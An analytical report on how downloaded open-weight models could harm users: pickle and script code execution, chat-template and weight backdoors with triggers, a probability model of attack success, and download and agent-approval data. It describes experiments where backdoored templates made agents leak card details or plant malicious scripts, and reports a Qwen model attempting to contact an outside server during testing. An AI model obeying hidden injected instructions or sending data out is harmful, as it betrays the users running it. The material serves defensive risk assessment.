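# Attacks through downloaded open-weight models: how plausible they are

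## How a downloaded model could harm the person who runs it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone may download and run on their own machine. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send requests over the internet. People choose open-weight models to save money, to retrain them for a special purpose, or to keep their data in-house.

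People who run a downloaded model depend on everyone who made, converted or hosted the file, which software engineers call a supply-chain risk. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper to apply this concern to machine learning, recommended using trusted sources and digitally signing every model. It also reported that one public model had a published checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) that did not match the file on offer. The uploader had probably changed the model and forgotten to update the checksum, but a user who compared the two could not have told this from tampering.

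### An ordinary download

Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant that runs on a laptop. The developer goes to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face, the largest. Each model there has a repository, a project page that holds the model files, a description and sometimes scripts. The company that trained the model usually publishes it at full precision, which is too big for a laptop. So the developer looks for a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer digits and needs much less memory.

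Most of these come from repackagers, third parties that convert, compress or adapt someone else's model and upload the result. They usually use GGUF, a format that bundles weights, settings and a chat template into a single file. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the format's compressed number types make it feasible to run large models on local devices. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site.

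The developer picks a version with a high download count and opens it in a runtime, the program that loads a model and produces its output. Common runtimes include llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. Finally, the developer connects the model to an agent harness, software that lets a model use tools, for example to run commands or read files. The assistant can now edit the developer's project.

All of this is normal practice, but the developer has relied on the company that trained the model, a repackager who may be a stranger, the hub, and the people who wrote the runtime and the harness. Much of the developer's confidence came from the download count, which measures popularity rather than safety. According to Fogel and colleagues, users treat high counts as an informal safety signal, but no independent check compares the bundled template with the original.

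### Code, template, weights

An attacker can put the harm in three parts of such a download.

The first way is through ordinary code, because some model files can run code when someone opens them. The best-known example is pickle, an older Python file format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as "a stack of instructions", which the computer carries out one after another as it loads the file and which can run any Python code. The alternative, safetensors, stores only numbers and so cannot run code when opened. But Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) found that pickle use was still pervasive in the major machine-learning frameworks.

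Scripts in the repository are a second way for a downloaded model to run code on the user's computer, since some models need their own loading program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found around 45,000 repositories, across five platforms, that execute arbitrary code while the model loads. This figure reflects common practice more than malice, because honest models with unusual designs ship loading code too. But it means many users have learned to run strangers' code routinely, and the same study found widespread confusion among developers about the settings that permit it.

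In a code-execution attack, the harm comes from ordinary malicious code that runs while a model is being set up or loaded. The attacker needs to control only one file in the repository. The code runs with the user's permissions before the model generates any text, so the attack works even if the model is useless or missing.

A subtler attack alters the chat template, a small program shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template adds markers to separate the user's words from the system's instructions, because a language model reads one long run of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The runtime executes the template on every request. Most users think of it as formatting, if they think of it at all, but it can contain conditions. An altered template can add an instruction to the model's input when a chosen phrase appears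 in the user's message, and produce the same text as the clean template for every other message.

This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. The attacker needs a genuine model file to alter and an account from which to publish it. The attacker does not need to train the model, change its weights or have access to the victim's machine, and comparing the weights with the original would reveal no difference. Fogel and colleagues tested the idea on eighteen models. When the trigger was present, the average share of correct answers to simple factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the share hardly changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a closely related attack, in which an attacker combines an unchanged model with an altered software wrapper and altered metadata,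 then uploads the bundle again, and users mistake it for an official release.

Template attacks are behaviour attacks, in which the harm comes from what the model says or does, but at least one software flaw has also let a malicious template run ordinary code on the user's machine. The flaw, catalogued in 2024, was in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, which executed templates without isolating them. Isolation fixes this flaw but doesn't stop a malicious template that only adds words to the model's input, since adding words is a template's normal function.

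An attacker can also put the backdoor in a third place, the weights themselves, by training or editing the model. This takes more skill and computing power than changing a few lines of a template, but the backdoor is harder to find because nobody can spot it by reading billions of numbers. The harm again comes during use, when the trigger occurs. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's NCSC that agencies from eight countries issued together, warns that such changes are hard to detect before testing. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) explains that even a model released under an open-source licence may come without its training data, so users cannot inspect how it came to behave as it does.

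A backdoor in the weights can also outlive the download. The developer may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as a threat of its own: a developer takes in a backdoored base model, trains it on clean data, and may or may not wash the backdoor out. (Weights can hide pieces of ordinary malware too, as the joint guidance notes. In that case the numbers are only a container, and something else has to reassemble the code and run it, so the harm belongs with code execution.)

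The harm a behaviour attack can do depends on what the model's output can affect. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the developer had not connected the harness, a bad template could still have led the model to produce wrong answers or insecure code for the developer to copy. With the harness connected, the model can act on a hidden instruction directly.

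### Six conditions and their product

An attack through a download succeeds only if six conditions all hold. The table lists them with a number for each. The numbers are invented, only to show how the arithmetic works. The example assumes that a criminal uploads a compressed coding model with an altered template while one million developers are looking for such a model.

| Condition | What must hold | Invented chance |
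|---|---|---|
| Placement | The malicious model is in a channel the victim uses | 0.9 |
| Selection | The victim picks it | 0.001 |
| Execution | The victim runs it in the way the attack needs | 0.5 |
| Trigger | The activating condition occurs | 0.2 |
| Reach | The machine holds something of value and the effect gets back to the attacker | 0.05 |
| Survival | Nobody removes the model first | 0.6 |

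Each number is the chance that a condition holds given that all the conditions above it hold. The chance of success against one developer is then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where p₁ is the chance of placement, p₂ the chance of selection given placement, and so on down the table. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same form for multi-stage cyberattacks and calls it an AND-gate, since every stage must succeed. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the conditions influence one another.

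With the invented numbers, the product is 0.0000027, or 2.7 in a million. Perfect execution, a rise from 0.5 to 1, would only double the criminal's chance of success, while perfect reach would multiply it by 20 and perfect selection by 1,000. However well the hidden instruction is written, the attack fails if nobody downloads the model. Halving any one factor halves the product, so it makes sense for the defender to start with whichever is easiest to lower.

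Of the million developers, 900 download the model. Each download has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003 chance of producing a victim, so the expected number of victims is 2.7. If the downloads are independent of one another, the chance of at least one victim is about 93%. The attack is therefore very likely to succeed for a criminal who does not care which developer is hit, even though the chance for any given developer is tiny. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The numbers of attackers and attempts may be less reliable than the probabilities. When nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one of the paper's scenarios, they disagreed far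 more about quantities than about probabilities.

Assuming that users' outcomes are independent can overstate the chance of at least one victim, though. Suppose the file's survival depends on a single event for all 900 users, such as a public warning that makes them all delete it before it does anything. The expected number of victims stays at 2.7, but the chance of at least one falls to about 59%, because in four cases out of ten the whole campaign fails. More downloads also don't help if a condition the attack needs is never met. For example, an attack that depends on sending data out will fail on all 900 machines if none of them has a network connection.

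The formula uses the probability of reach given that the trigger has fired, which people can easily confuse with the overall probability of reach. Attackers choose triggers, and they can choose one that fires when there is something to steal. Fogel and colleagues showed this with a web-browsing shopping agent. Their template stayed dormant until payment card fields appeared. In all four trials that got that far, the card details reached a server standing in for the attacker's, and in three trials that never reached a checkout, nothing was sent. Suppose one session in twenty involves a payment. Estimating trigger and reach separately, at 0.05 each, and multiplying them gives 0.0025. The right figure is close to 0.05, twenty times higher, because reach is nearly certain once this trigger has fired. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its own estimates neglect correlation between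 stages.

Some conditions can be met in more than one way. A criminal can upload to two hubs, so that placement fails only if both uploads fail. One repository can contain both a malicious script and a malicious template, so that execution succeeds if either runs. Reach can also extend to machines other than the victim's. In another of the template experiments, a coding agent added a malicious script to the web application it was building, and the theft took place in the browsers of people who later opened the application. Reach also depends on whether the model follows the hidden instruction. Once triggered, the instruction achieved its aim in 61% of runs with one small model on a standard agent test and in 19% with another.

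The chance of success also depends on where the attack is placed. Malicious code in a pickle file runs on loading and needs no trigger, so p₄ in the example would rise from 0.2 to 1, making success five times as likely. But the hub scans every uploaded pickle file for suspicious imports. If scanning and the resulting alarm cut the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.12, that cancels the fivefold gain. Determining which effect is larger requires data.

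Laboratory experiments mostly measure the lower half of the table. The researchers place the model, select it and run it themselves, so the first three conditions hold by design. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), an early study of this gap, surveyed industrial practitioners about whether their organisations re-used other people's models and whether outsiders could get the access that attack papers assume. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in a paper has a high p₄ and p₅, at least for the set-up tested, but the product could still be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one.

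### Three kinds of attacker

The criminal in the example will take any victim. Placement costs almost nothing, because it only requires opening an account and uploading a file. Selection is the hardest step, because the upload competes with well-known repackagers and the original developer. Criminals can use a famous name, as whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026 did, but the name also draws attention, which makes the upload less likely to survive. Reach matters less, because someone among the victims will have saved passwords or a cryptocurrency wallet.

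An intruder targeting one particular organisation has far fewer potential victims. If the organisation employs twenty developers and the other invented numbers stay the same, the expected number of successes is 0.000054, about one chance in 18,500. The intruder therefore has to raise selection by learning what the organisation downloads and getting the malicious copy in front of the right people. The organisation's machines may also have stricter network rules than a hobbyist's laptop. However, a trigger phrase that only this organisation uses would keep the backdoor inactive elsewhere, making it less likely that a stranger finds it first. Murray and colleagues use a scale from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. This sort of patient espionage belongs near the upper end, and they pair OC5 with government and defence targets. None of their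 nine scenarios begins with a downloaded model, but they favoured types of attack with a long record, so the absence is better evidence about past attacks than about what is possible.

The third attacker is the developer of a widely used model, or a state that can give that developer orders. This attacker already meets the conditions that the criminal fails to meet. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* put downloads of Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at more than 3 billion by August 2026. Uber Eats has built search and delivery functions on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer-service chatbot relies on it heavily. Such a developer controls the original weights, so checking that a copy matches them would not show whether the model is safe.

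The steps after selection remain hard. The trigger has to fire for the victims who matter but never for the thousands of people who test a popular model, because one confirmed discovery would make customers drop the whole product line. The backdoor also has to survive compression by repackagers and fine-tuning by users. To send data out, it needs a network connection. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried during a security test to send a test string to an Alibaba cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere estimates that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts.

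Cutting the network connection stopped Alibaba's model from reaching a server in China. Cohere could not establish whether anyone intended the attempts as an attack. The outside researchers in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought they were more likely behavior left over from training, since Alibaba probably trained the model in practice environments that stored files on its own cloud. US officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could steal users' data, but according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, nobody has produced solid evidence of this.

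## What download records show about who takes which models

The worked example assumed that the criminal's upload would get 900 downloads. Hugging Face's download records are the best public evidence on whether an unknown uploader could expect anywhere near that many.

### Most uploads attract almost nobody

A model's page on Hugging Face shows only recent downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal logs to reconstruct the full weekly history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts one download per user per day, so that a script fetching the same file repeatedly does not dominate the counts. It also excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, since few people besides the uploader use them. The remaining data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the hub.

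A stranger's upload is best compared with the dropped models. There were more than a million of these, over half the hub, and together they received 2.4% of all downloads. That is an average of roughly 50 downloads each over a model's entire life, some of them probably by the uploader. The 900 downloads in the worked example therefore look high for someone who uploads a file and does nothing to promote it.

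Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models of each week for 265 weeks. The list changes, so this gave them 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. People often misquote this figure. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes the 49.6% to 200 models, or 0.01% of the hub, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* contains the same error. The correct share is about 0.15% of models, so downloads are still highly concentrated.

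Downloads are even more concentrated in newer figures. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's August 2026 report, 85.6% of the 2.96 million public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories took 99.2% of all downloads. These shares don't fit the older ones, because they imply that about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier, and lifetime counts don't go down. Hugging Face probably counted differently, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The number of models competing for downloads also keeps growing, and the hub had more than 3 million public models in December, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026).

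New models rarely reach the top of the download rankings. None of the 25 most downloaded models in August 2026 came out that year, and thirteen dated from 2022. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meaning. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, in a snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026, this model accounted for 9.1% of the downloads and the top 100 accounted for 53.4%.

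The most downloaded models are a poor guide to where a behaviour attack could work, though. A model that only compares sentences writes no text and follows no instructions, so a malicious copy would have to contain ordinary malicious code to do much harm. Text-generating models made up only about 20% of 2025 downloads in the sample that annotators labelled by hand for Longpre and colleagues.

### A famous developer, someone else's file

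Concentrated downloads protect users only if they download from the accounts they trust, and often they do not. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models, received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. That was more than the two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%), received together through their own accounts. Three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received more than 22%.

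People download quantized models mainly because of size. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, and quantized models went from 1.1% of downloads to 12.2%. The original developers often leave quantization to others. The AI Wire reports that of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub, Qwen itself had published 54. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, so each has on average about sixty GGUF versions, almost all from third parties.

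Others then build on the converted copies. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantized models and versions ready for further training. It is the third-largest source of derivative models, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. A change to one of Unsloth's files could therefore end up in models that other people train and publish under their own names.

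This helps an attacker, who doesn't have to pass as Alibaba because users already expect to see an unfamiliar name above a converted file. But a newcomer's conversion has to compete with those of the leading repackagers. The sixty available versions may not be equally likely to be downloaded, and counting conversions doesn't show how many people took each one. The 54 official files may well get far more than their share of the downloads.

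Uploading soon after a model's release could help a newcomer. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) recorded 822,000 downloads of one mid-sized Qwen3.5 model in its first seven days. If demand for converted copies were just as large, an upload that drew one in every thousand downloads would get about 800 in a week, close to the example's 900. It is unclear whether an unknown account could get even that share, because the published records don't split first-week downloads by how established the repackager was.

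Models from unaffiliated users, meaning accounts with no organisation behind them, received 33.8% of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues trace the rise of these accounts largely to image generation, where hobbyists published thousands of small add-ons that give pictures a particular style. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people get language models from strangers. It is better evidence that a person without an institution can build a large audience on the hub. Two such accounts, alvdansen and openfree, were among the year's ten most downloaded developers.

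Coding agents sometimes choose models too. They now search the hub directly, and Hugging Face has counted tens of millions of requests from them. Its data show which agent software made each request, but not which models the agents picked or why. An agent that chooses by name and download count could be as easy to fool as a hurried developer.

### Whose models people want

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 main language models from the leading developers. American models had more cumulative downloads than Chinese ones until the summer of 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese total was 1.15 billion and the American total 723 million. Qwen had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama family. These counts cover the developers' own releases, and Lambert and Brand deliberately leave GGUF copies out of their tally of derived models. So although the counts are good evidence of which developers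 attract users, they are weak evidence of whose files those users run.

Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't depend on downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles with software trained to separate papers that used a language model from papers that only mentioned one. It found 157,446 papers that used one from January 2023 to June 2026. The most informative are those that used a single model family, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of them, while Llama had fallen from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

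The worldwide totals hide a large difference between countries. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution behind them used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China the share was 9.2%, and 18.5% used an open-weight model from somewhere else. So researchers outside China were still twice as likely to pick a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one, and the global totals overstate how far they have moved to Qwen. (Scientists are not typical customers either, and papers appear months after their authors chose a model.)

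The shift in downloads toward Chinese models changes which releases a criminal would want to imitate. It doesn't show whether the Chinese developers themselves deserve suspicion.

### What a download is not

Lambert and Brand define a download as any web request to the service that hosts the model's files, so one person or machine can generate many downloads. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that fetching a whole repository can count as more than one download for some formats.

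Automated downloads can make a little-used model look popular. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a very small model that is downloaded by the automated tests the developers of the runtime vLLM run on their software. Hardly anyone uses it for anything else. To limit the distortion, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old in many of their analyses, reasoning that after a year people have usually moved on to a better model while scripts keep downloading the old one.

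Downloads by automated tests are the least useful for measuring a model's popularity, but they can still matter for security. A code-execution attack could compromise the test machine, which loads the file and may hold passwords or access keys, though the attacker would have to tamper with the exact repository that the test fetches. A behaviour attack would not work on an automated test, because nobody acts on what the model writes.

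The download count shown on a model's page is not cleaned in this way. Because it is a count of requests, an uploader can raise it without gaining any real users, as whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026 appears to have done. Lambert and Brand had a related problem in their count of derived models, where a jump in June 2024 turned out to be mostly spam that their filter had missed.

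Other errors make the count too low. A company can download a model once and copy it to thousands of its own machines, and cloud providers keep stored copies. People also download models from other sources, such as ModelScope in China and Ollama's library. Someone who gets a malicious model from one of these does not appear in Hugging Face's records.

Together these problems can change a total several times over. Business Standard reported 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million in February, which at that pace would be a little over 900 million in six months. Growth may explain part of the gap, but the larger figure probably also includes downloads that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as those of versions made by other people. They argue that rankings and trends are still reliable because the other usage data they checked show the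 same patterns. That seems right for comparing Qwen with Llama, but it is less reassuring for a small repository with a few hundred downloads, where one script could account for nearly all of them.

### Users who download nothing

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because a hosting company runs the model for them, much as the developer of a closed model would.

This kind of use grew quickly in 2026. Vercel, a web development company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports from Vercel's data that open-weight models handled 7% of the text passing through the gateway at the end of 2025 and more than 71% in September 2026, though only about 23% of the spending. Lambert and Brand describe a large open model that Xiaomi released in December 2025. By January it was processing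 27.2% of the text handled by the leading open models on OpenRouter, a similar service, but Hugging Face's download records showed no comparable uptake.

Neither service is a fair sample of all users. Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on OpenRouter's data because its customers are a limited group and its figures favour models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. Vercel's 71% is the share of hosted use that goes to open-weight models, not the share of open-weight users who go through a host. There seems to be no published count of that second share, which would require adding up private use on laptops and company servers that nobody observes. At most, the 2026 figures show that hosted use is large and growing, and that a model's total use can be far greater than its downloads suggest.

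Customers who rent a model rely on the host to choose which copy to run. Malicious code in a model file would run on the host's servers, which usually don't hold the customer's passwords or documents. A large host probably gets the weights from the original developer and checks them more carefully than a hobbyist would. If it did load an altered model, though, everyone using that model through the host would be exposed to its altered behaviour at once. A customer who connected the model to an agent harness would be exposed in much the same way as someone running it at home, because the harness carries out the model's commands on the customer's side. Renting also doesn't protect against a backdoor that the original developer put in the weights.

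## Where downloaded models run and what users check first

A downloaded model does harm only if someone runs it in the way the attack needs, on a machine that holds something worth stealing. The worked example used invented probabilities of 0.5 for the first condition (execution) and 0.05 for the second (reach). The true values depend on what machines people use, what they connect to the model, and what they check before loading a file or approving a command.

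### Machines that anyone can contact

Researchers can count some of the machines that run downloaded models by scanning the internet for them. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for copies of Ollama that would answer a request from anyone. Over 293 days they found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. About 23,000 of these (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while 36% appeared only once.

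These machines are a biased sample of the places where people run models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, so the scan missed every laptop with the usual setting. It also missed every company server behind a firewall and everyone who uses a different runtime. It may have counted some machines more than once, since the addresses of home internet connections often change.

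The machines that the scan missed are no safer from a malicious download. An attacker breaking into a machine from outside needs it to accept connections, but malicious code in a model file is already on the machine and can open its own outward connection, which home routers normally allow.

An open machine makes a behaviour attack easier to trigger. If its owner has installed a backdoored model, the attacker can send the trigger phrase directly and read the reply, without waiting for the owner to type the phrase. The attacker gains little from this unless the model has access to private information. SentinelLABS found set-ups that looked like document search, where a model answers questions from a store of files, but did not say how many.

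The scan does not make clear whether most of these machines are home computers. One classification put 56% of them on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Another put 32% on large cloud companies' networks and 32% on telecom or residential networks, with 16% unclassified. Cheap rented servers tended to stay online and keep a model running. Machines on home and telecom networks held more models but ran them less often, which fits people who download several models and try them occasionally. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 30% of the machines were in China and just over 20% in the United States.

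The models varied much less than the machines. One compressed format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of machines, and the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families took the top three places however the researchers counted. SentinelLABS calls this a monoculture and warns that one flaw could affect a large part of it at once. That worry is reasonable for a flaw in how runtimes handle the format, but it applies less to a malicious download, because Q4_K_M is a method of rounding weights that thousands of different files use. Machines with the same format may have files from different repackagers, so an attacker who corrupted one repackager's file would reach only the people who chose it. A criminal can still use the uniformity to decide which format to upload, and someone who hides a backdoor in the original weights can use it to decide which compression the backdoor most needs to survive.

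### What the "tools" label means

More than 48% of the machines advertised tool use. SentinelLABS describes the 38% of them that listed only text generation and tools as systems "wired to interface with external software, APIs, or file systems". It also says that tool use lets nearly half of the machines execute code. If that were right, behaviour attacks could exploit a very large number of agents.

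Ollama's documentation suggests instead that the label describes a feature the model supports. Ollama's *Show model details* includes the label in the information about a model, under a heading defined as a "List of supported features". The code documentation in pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026) likewise describes the function that produces the list as returning "the capabilities that the model supports". One uploader on Hugging Face writes, in a note about a *Modelfile* (the settings file that goes with a model in Ollama), that the software assigns the label by searching the model's template for references to tools. The note is a weak source, but it agrees with the official pages.

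In the examples in Ollama's *Tool calling*, an application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up the temperature in a city. The model may reply with a request to use one, and the application then runs the function itself and sends back the result. Ollama only passes text between the application and the model. A machine can therefore carry the "tools" label even if its owner has never connected a tool. A stranger who offers the machine tools would have to run them on the stranger's own computer.

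The 48% is the share of machines with a model that could drive an agent, and the share that actually do is probably much lower. The three most common size bands on the scanned machines only cover models with up to 14 billion weights. Ollama's documentation recommends larger models for coding agents, including one with 30 billion weights that needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Connecting an agent is easy for anyone with the hardware, though, because a single command sets up Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness, to work with a downloaded model.

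Section 1 described how a runtime executes the bundled chat template on every request, but according to the documentation, Ollama does this only for some models. For others, its own code builds the text that the model reads, so an altered template in a GGUF file would do nothing. It is unclear how many popular models fall into each group, and therefore how much this reduces the chance of execution. A criminal who relied on the template alone would lose some of the victims who had already chosen the file.

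### What a malicious model could touch

On a shared server, as with a rented model, the two kinds of attack affect different machines. Suppose a company puts a downloaded model on one server and ten developers connect to it from agent harnesses on their own laptops. A malicious script in the model's repository would compromise the server, while an altered template would give hidden instructions to all ten agents, each with access to a different laptop.

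The table compares five common settings, based on how runtimes and harnesses work. It describes typical set-ups, so an owner could do better or worse depending on how careful they are. A cloud notebook is a web page for writing code that runs on a rented machine.

| Where the model runs | What malicious code could touch | What altered behaviour could touch |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, chat only | Personal files, saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets | What the user believes, and anything copied from the answers |
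| Developer's workstation with an agent harness | The same, plus source code and access keys | Every file and command that the harness allows |
| Company server | Data and keys on the server, and systems that trust it | Every employee or product that sends it requests |
| Cloud notebook | Data, keys and online storage connected to the session | The user's analysis, and any code run from the answers |
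| Isolated test machine | Test files, as long as the isolation holds | The test results |

For someone who only chats with a model, a code-execution attack is far more dangerous than an altered model. Connecting the model to a harness removes most of this difference, although an altered model still has to act through software that may ask for the user's approval first.

A company server probably holds fewer personal passwords than a laptop and may have stricter network rules, but one bad download there affects everyone who depends on it. A cloud notebook starts with less data to steal, and the provider often discards the machine after the session. But people do connect notebooks to company data, and the machine needs an internet connection to be useful, so malicious code can send stolen data out. An isolated machine, such as the one in Cohere's test of the Qwen model, has no connection for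 sending data out.

How downloaders divide among these settings is unknown, but a survey of people who use coding agents gives an idea of what is on the machines in the second row. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About 52% worked on projects with proprietary or confidential code, 49% with sensitive data and 38% with production systems, which real customers use. Such a developer's machine very likely holds something of value, so the example's 0.05 for reach would be too low unless network rules stop the data from leaving or the hidden instruction fails.

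The respondents are not a representative sample. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Most used agents that normally run on closed models, such as Claude Code (79%). Someone who downloads a model because company data must stay in-house may well have more to lose than the average respondent, and a hobbyist may have less.

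### How often agents act without asking

Most agent harnesses give the user a chance to stop a malicious command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most asked for approval of every command or outside request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran commands without asking inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and asked only when a command would reach outside it.

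Users often give up the chance to review an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and that about 62% of users had used that mode or had clicked "don't ask again" for commands. When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.

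Approving 97% of commands would be sensible if nearly all of them were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people reject a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

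If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and users in the other three quarters approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, a rough estimate is that 90% of dangerous commands would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864). This is probably too high, because it assumes people approve commands on their own computers as readily as the testers did in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. But the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a command look routine.

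Anthropic published the data to justify replacing manual prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The check became the default on several of its subscription plans in August. The announcement covers those plans and several cloud services but does not mention using Claude Code with a downloaded model, so people who do this may still have to rely on the prompts.

Wu and colleagues found the same habit in a survey, where 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). An attack that steals data usually needs both kinds of action, so a user who pays attention to file access could still stop it. About 53% restricted what their agents could access, which works even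 when nobody is paying attention.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The heaviest users may still delegate more in ways the survey did not measure, so the result doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. But it gives little reason to expect warnings about malicious models to change how people handle prompts.

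Some behaviour attacks never trigger a suspicious prompt. In Fogel and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent added a harmful script to the application it was building. Because editing files was the agent's job, only someone who read the code could have caught the attack. About 52% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. Most of the others would have trouble working out afterwards what a malicious model had done, which helps an attack survive.

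### Flagged models in public code

Code-execution attacks depend on how people load a file, and much of the code that loads models is public. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 and searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for their exact names. They found 21,313 references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) across 5,040 repositories.

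A model is "flagged" when a scanner finds something unsafe or suspicious in it, such as a pickle file that can run code, even if nobody has shown the model to be malicious. The most referenced model on the list, with 976 references, is a tiny one that Hugging Face published for automated tests. The list also includes YOLO11, an image-recognition model that its developer, Ultralytics, published under its own name and that other people have adapted at least 100 times. Scans of the hubs are the evidence to use for estimating how many flagged models are malicious.

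The 22.1% could also overstate the danger, because a model's name in a file does not prove that anyone ran the code, and GitHub has many abandoned experiments alongside working products. It could understate the danger too, because the search missed private code and programs that assemble the model's name while running. Without the same figure for unflagged models, there is also no way to tell whether the flags deterred anyone.

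Some of the references are in software that people depend on. The most used flagged model outside testing is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 repositories refer to it. One belongs to Activepieces, an automation platform that includes the model in its Hugging Face plug-in and publishes packaged copies of its software. Other users had trained 24 new models from the classifier, and only four of these had moved to safetensors. Someone who downloads one of the other 20 may never see the warning on the original.

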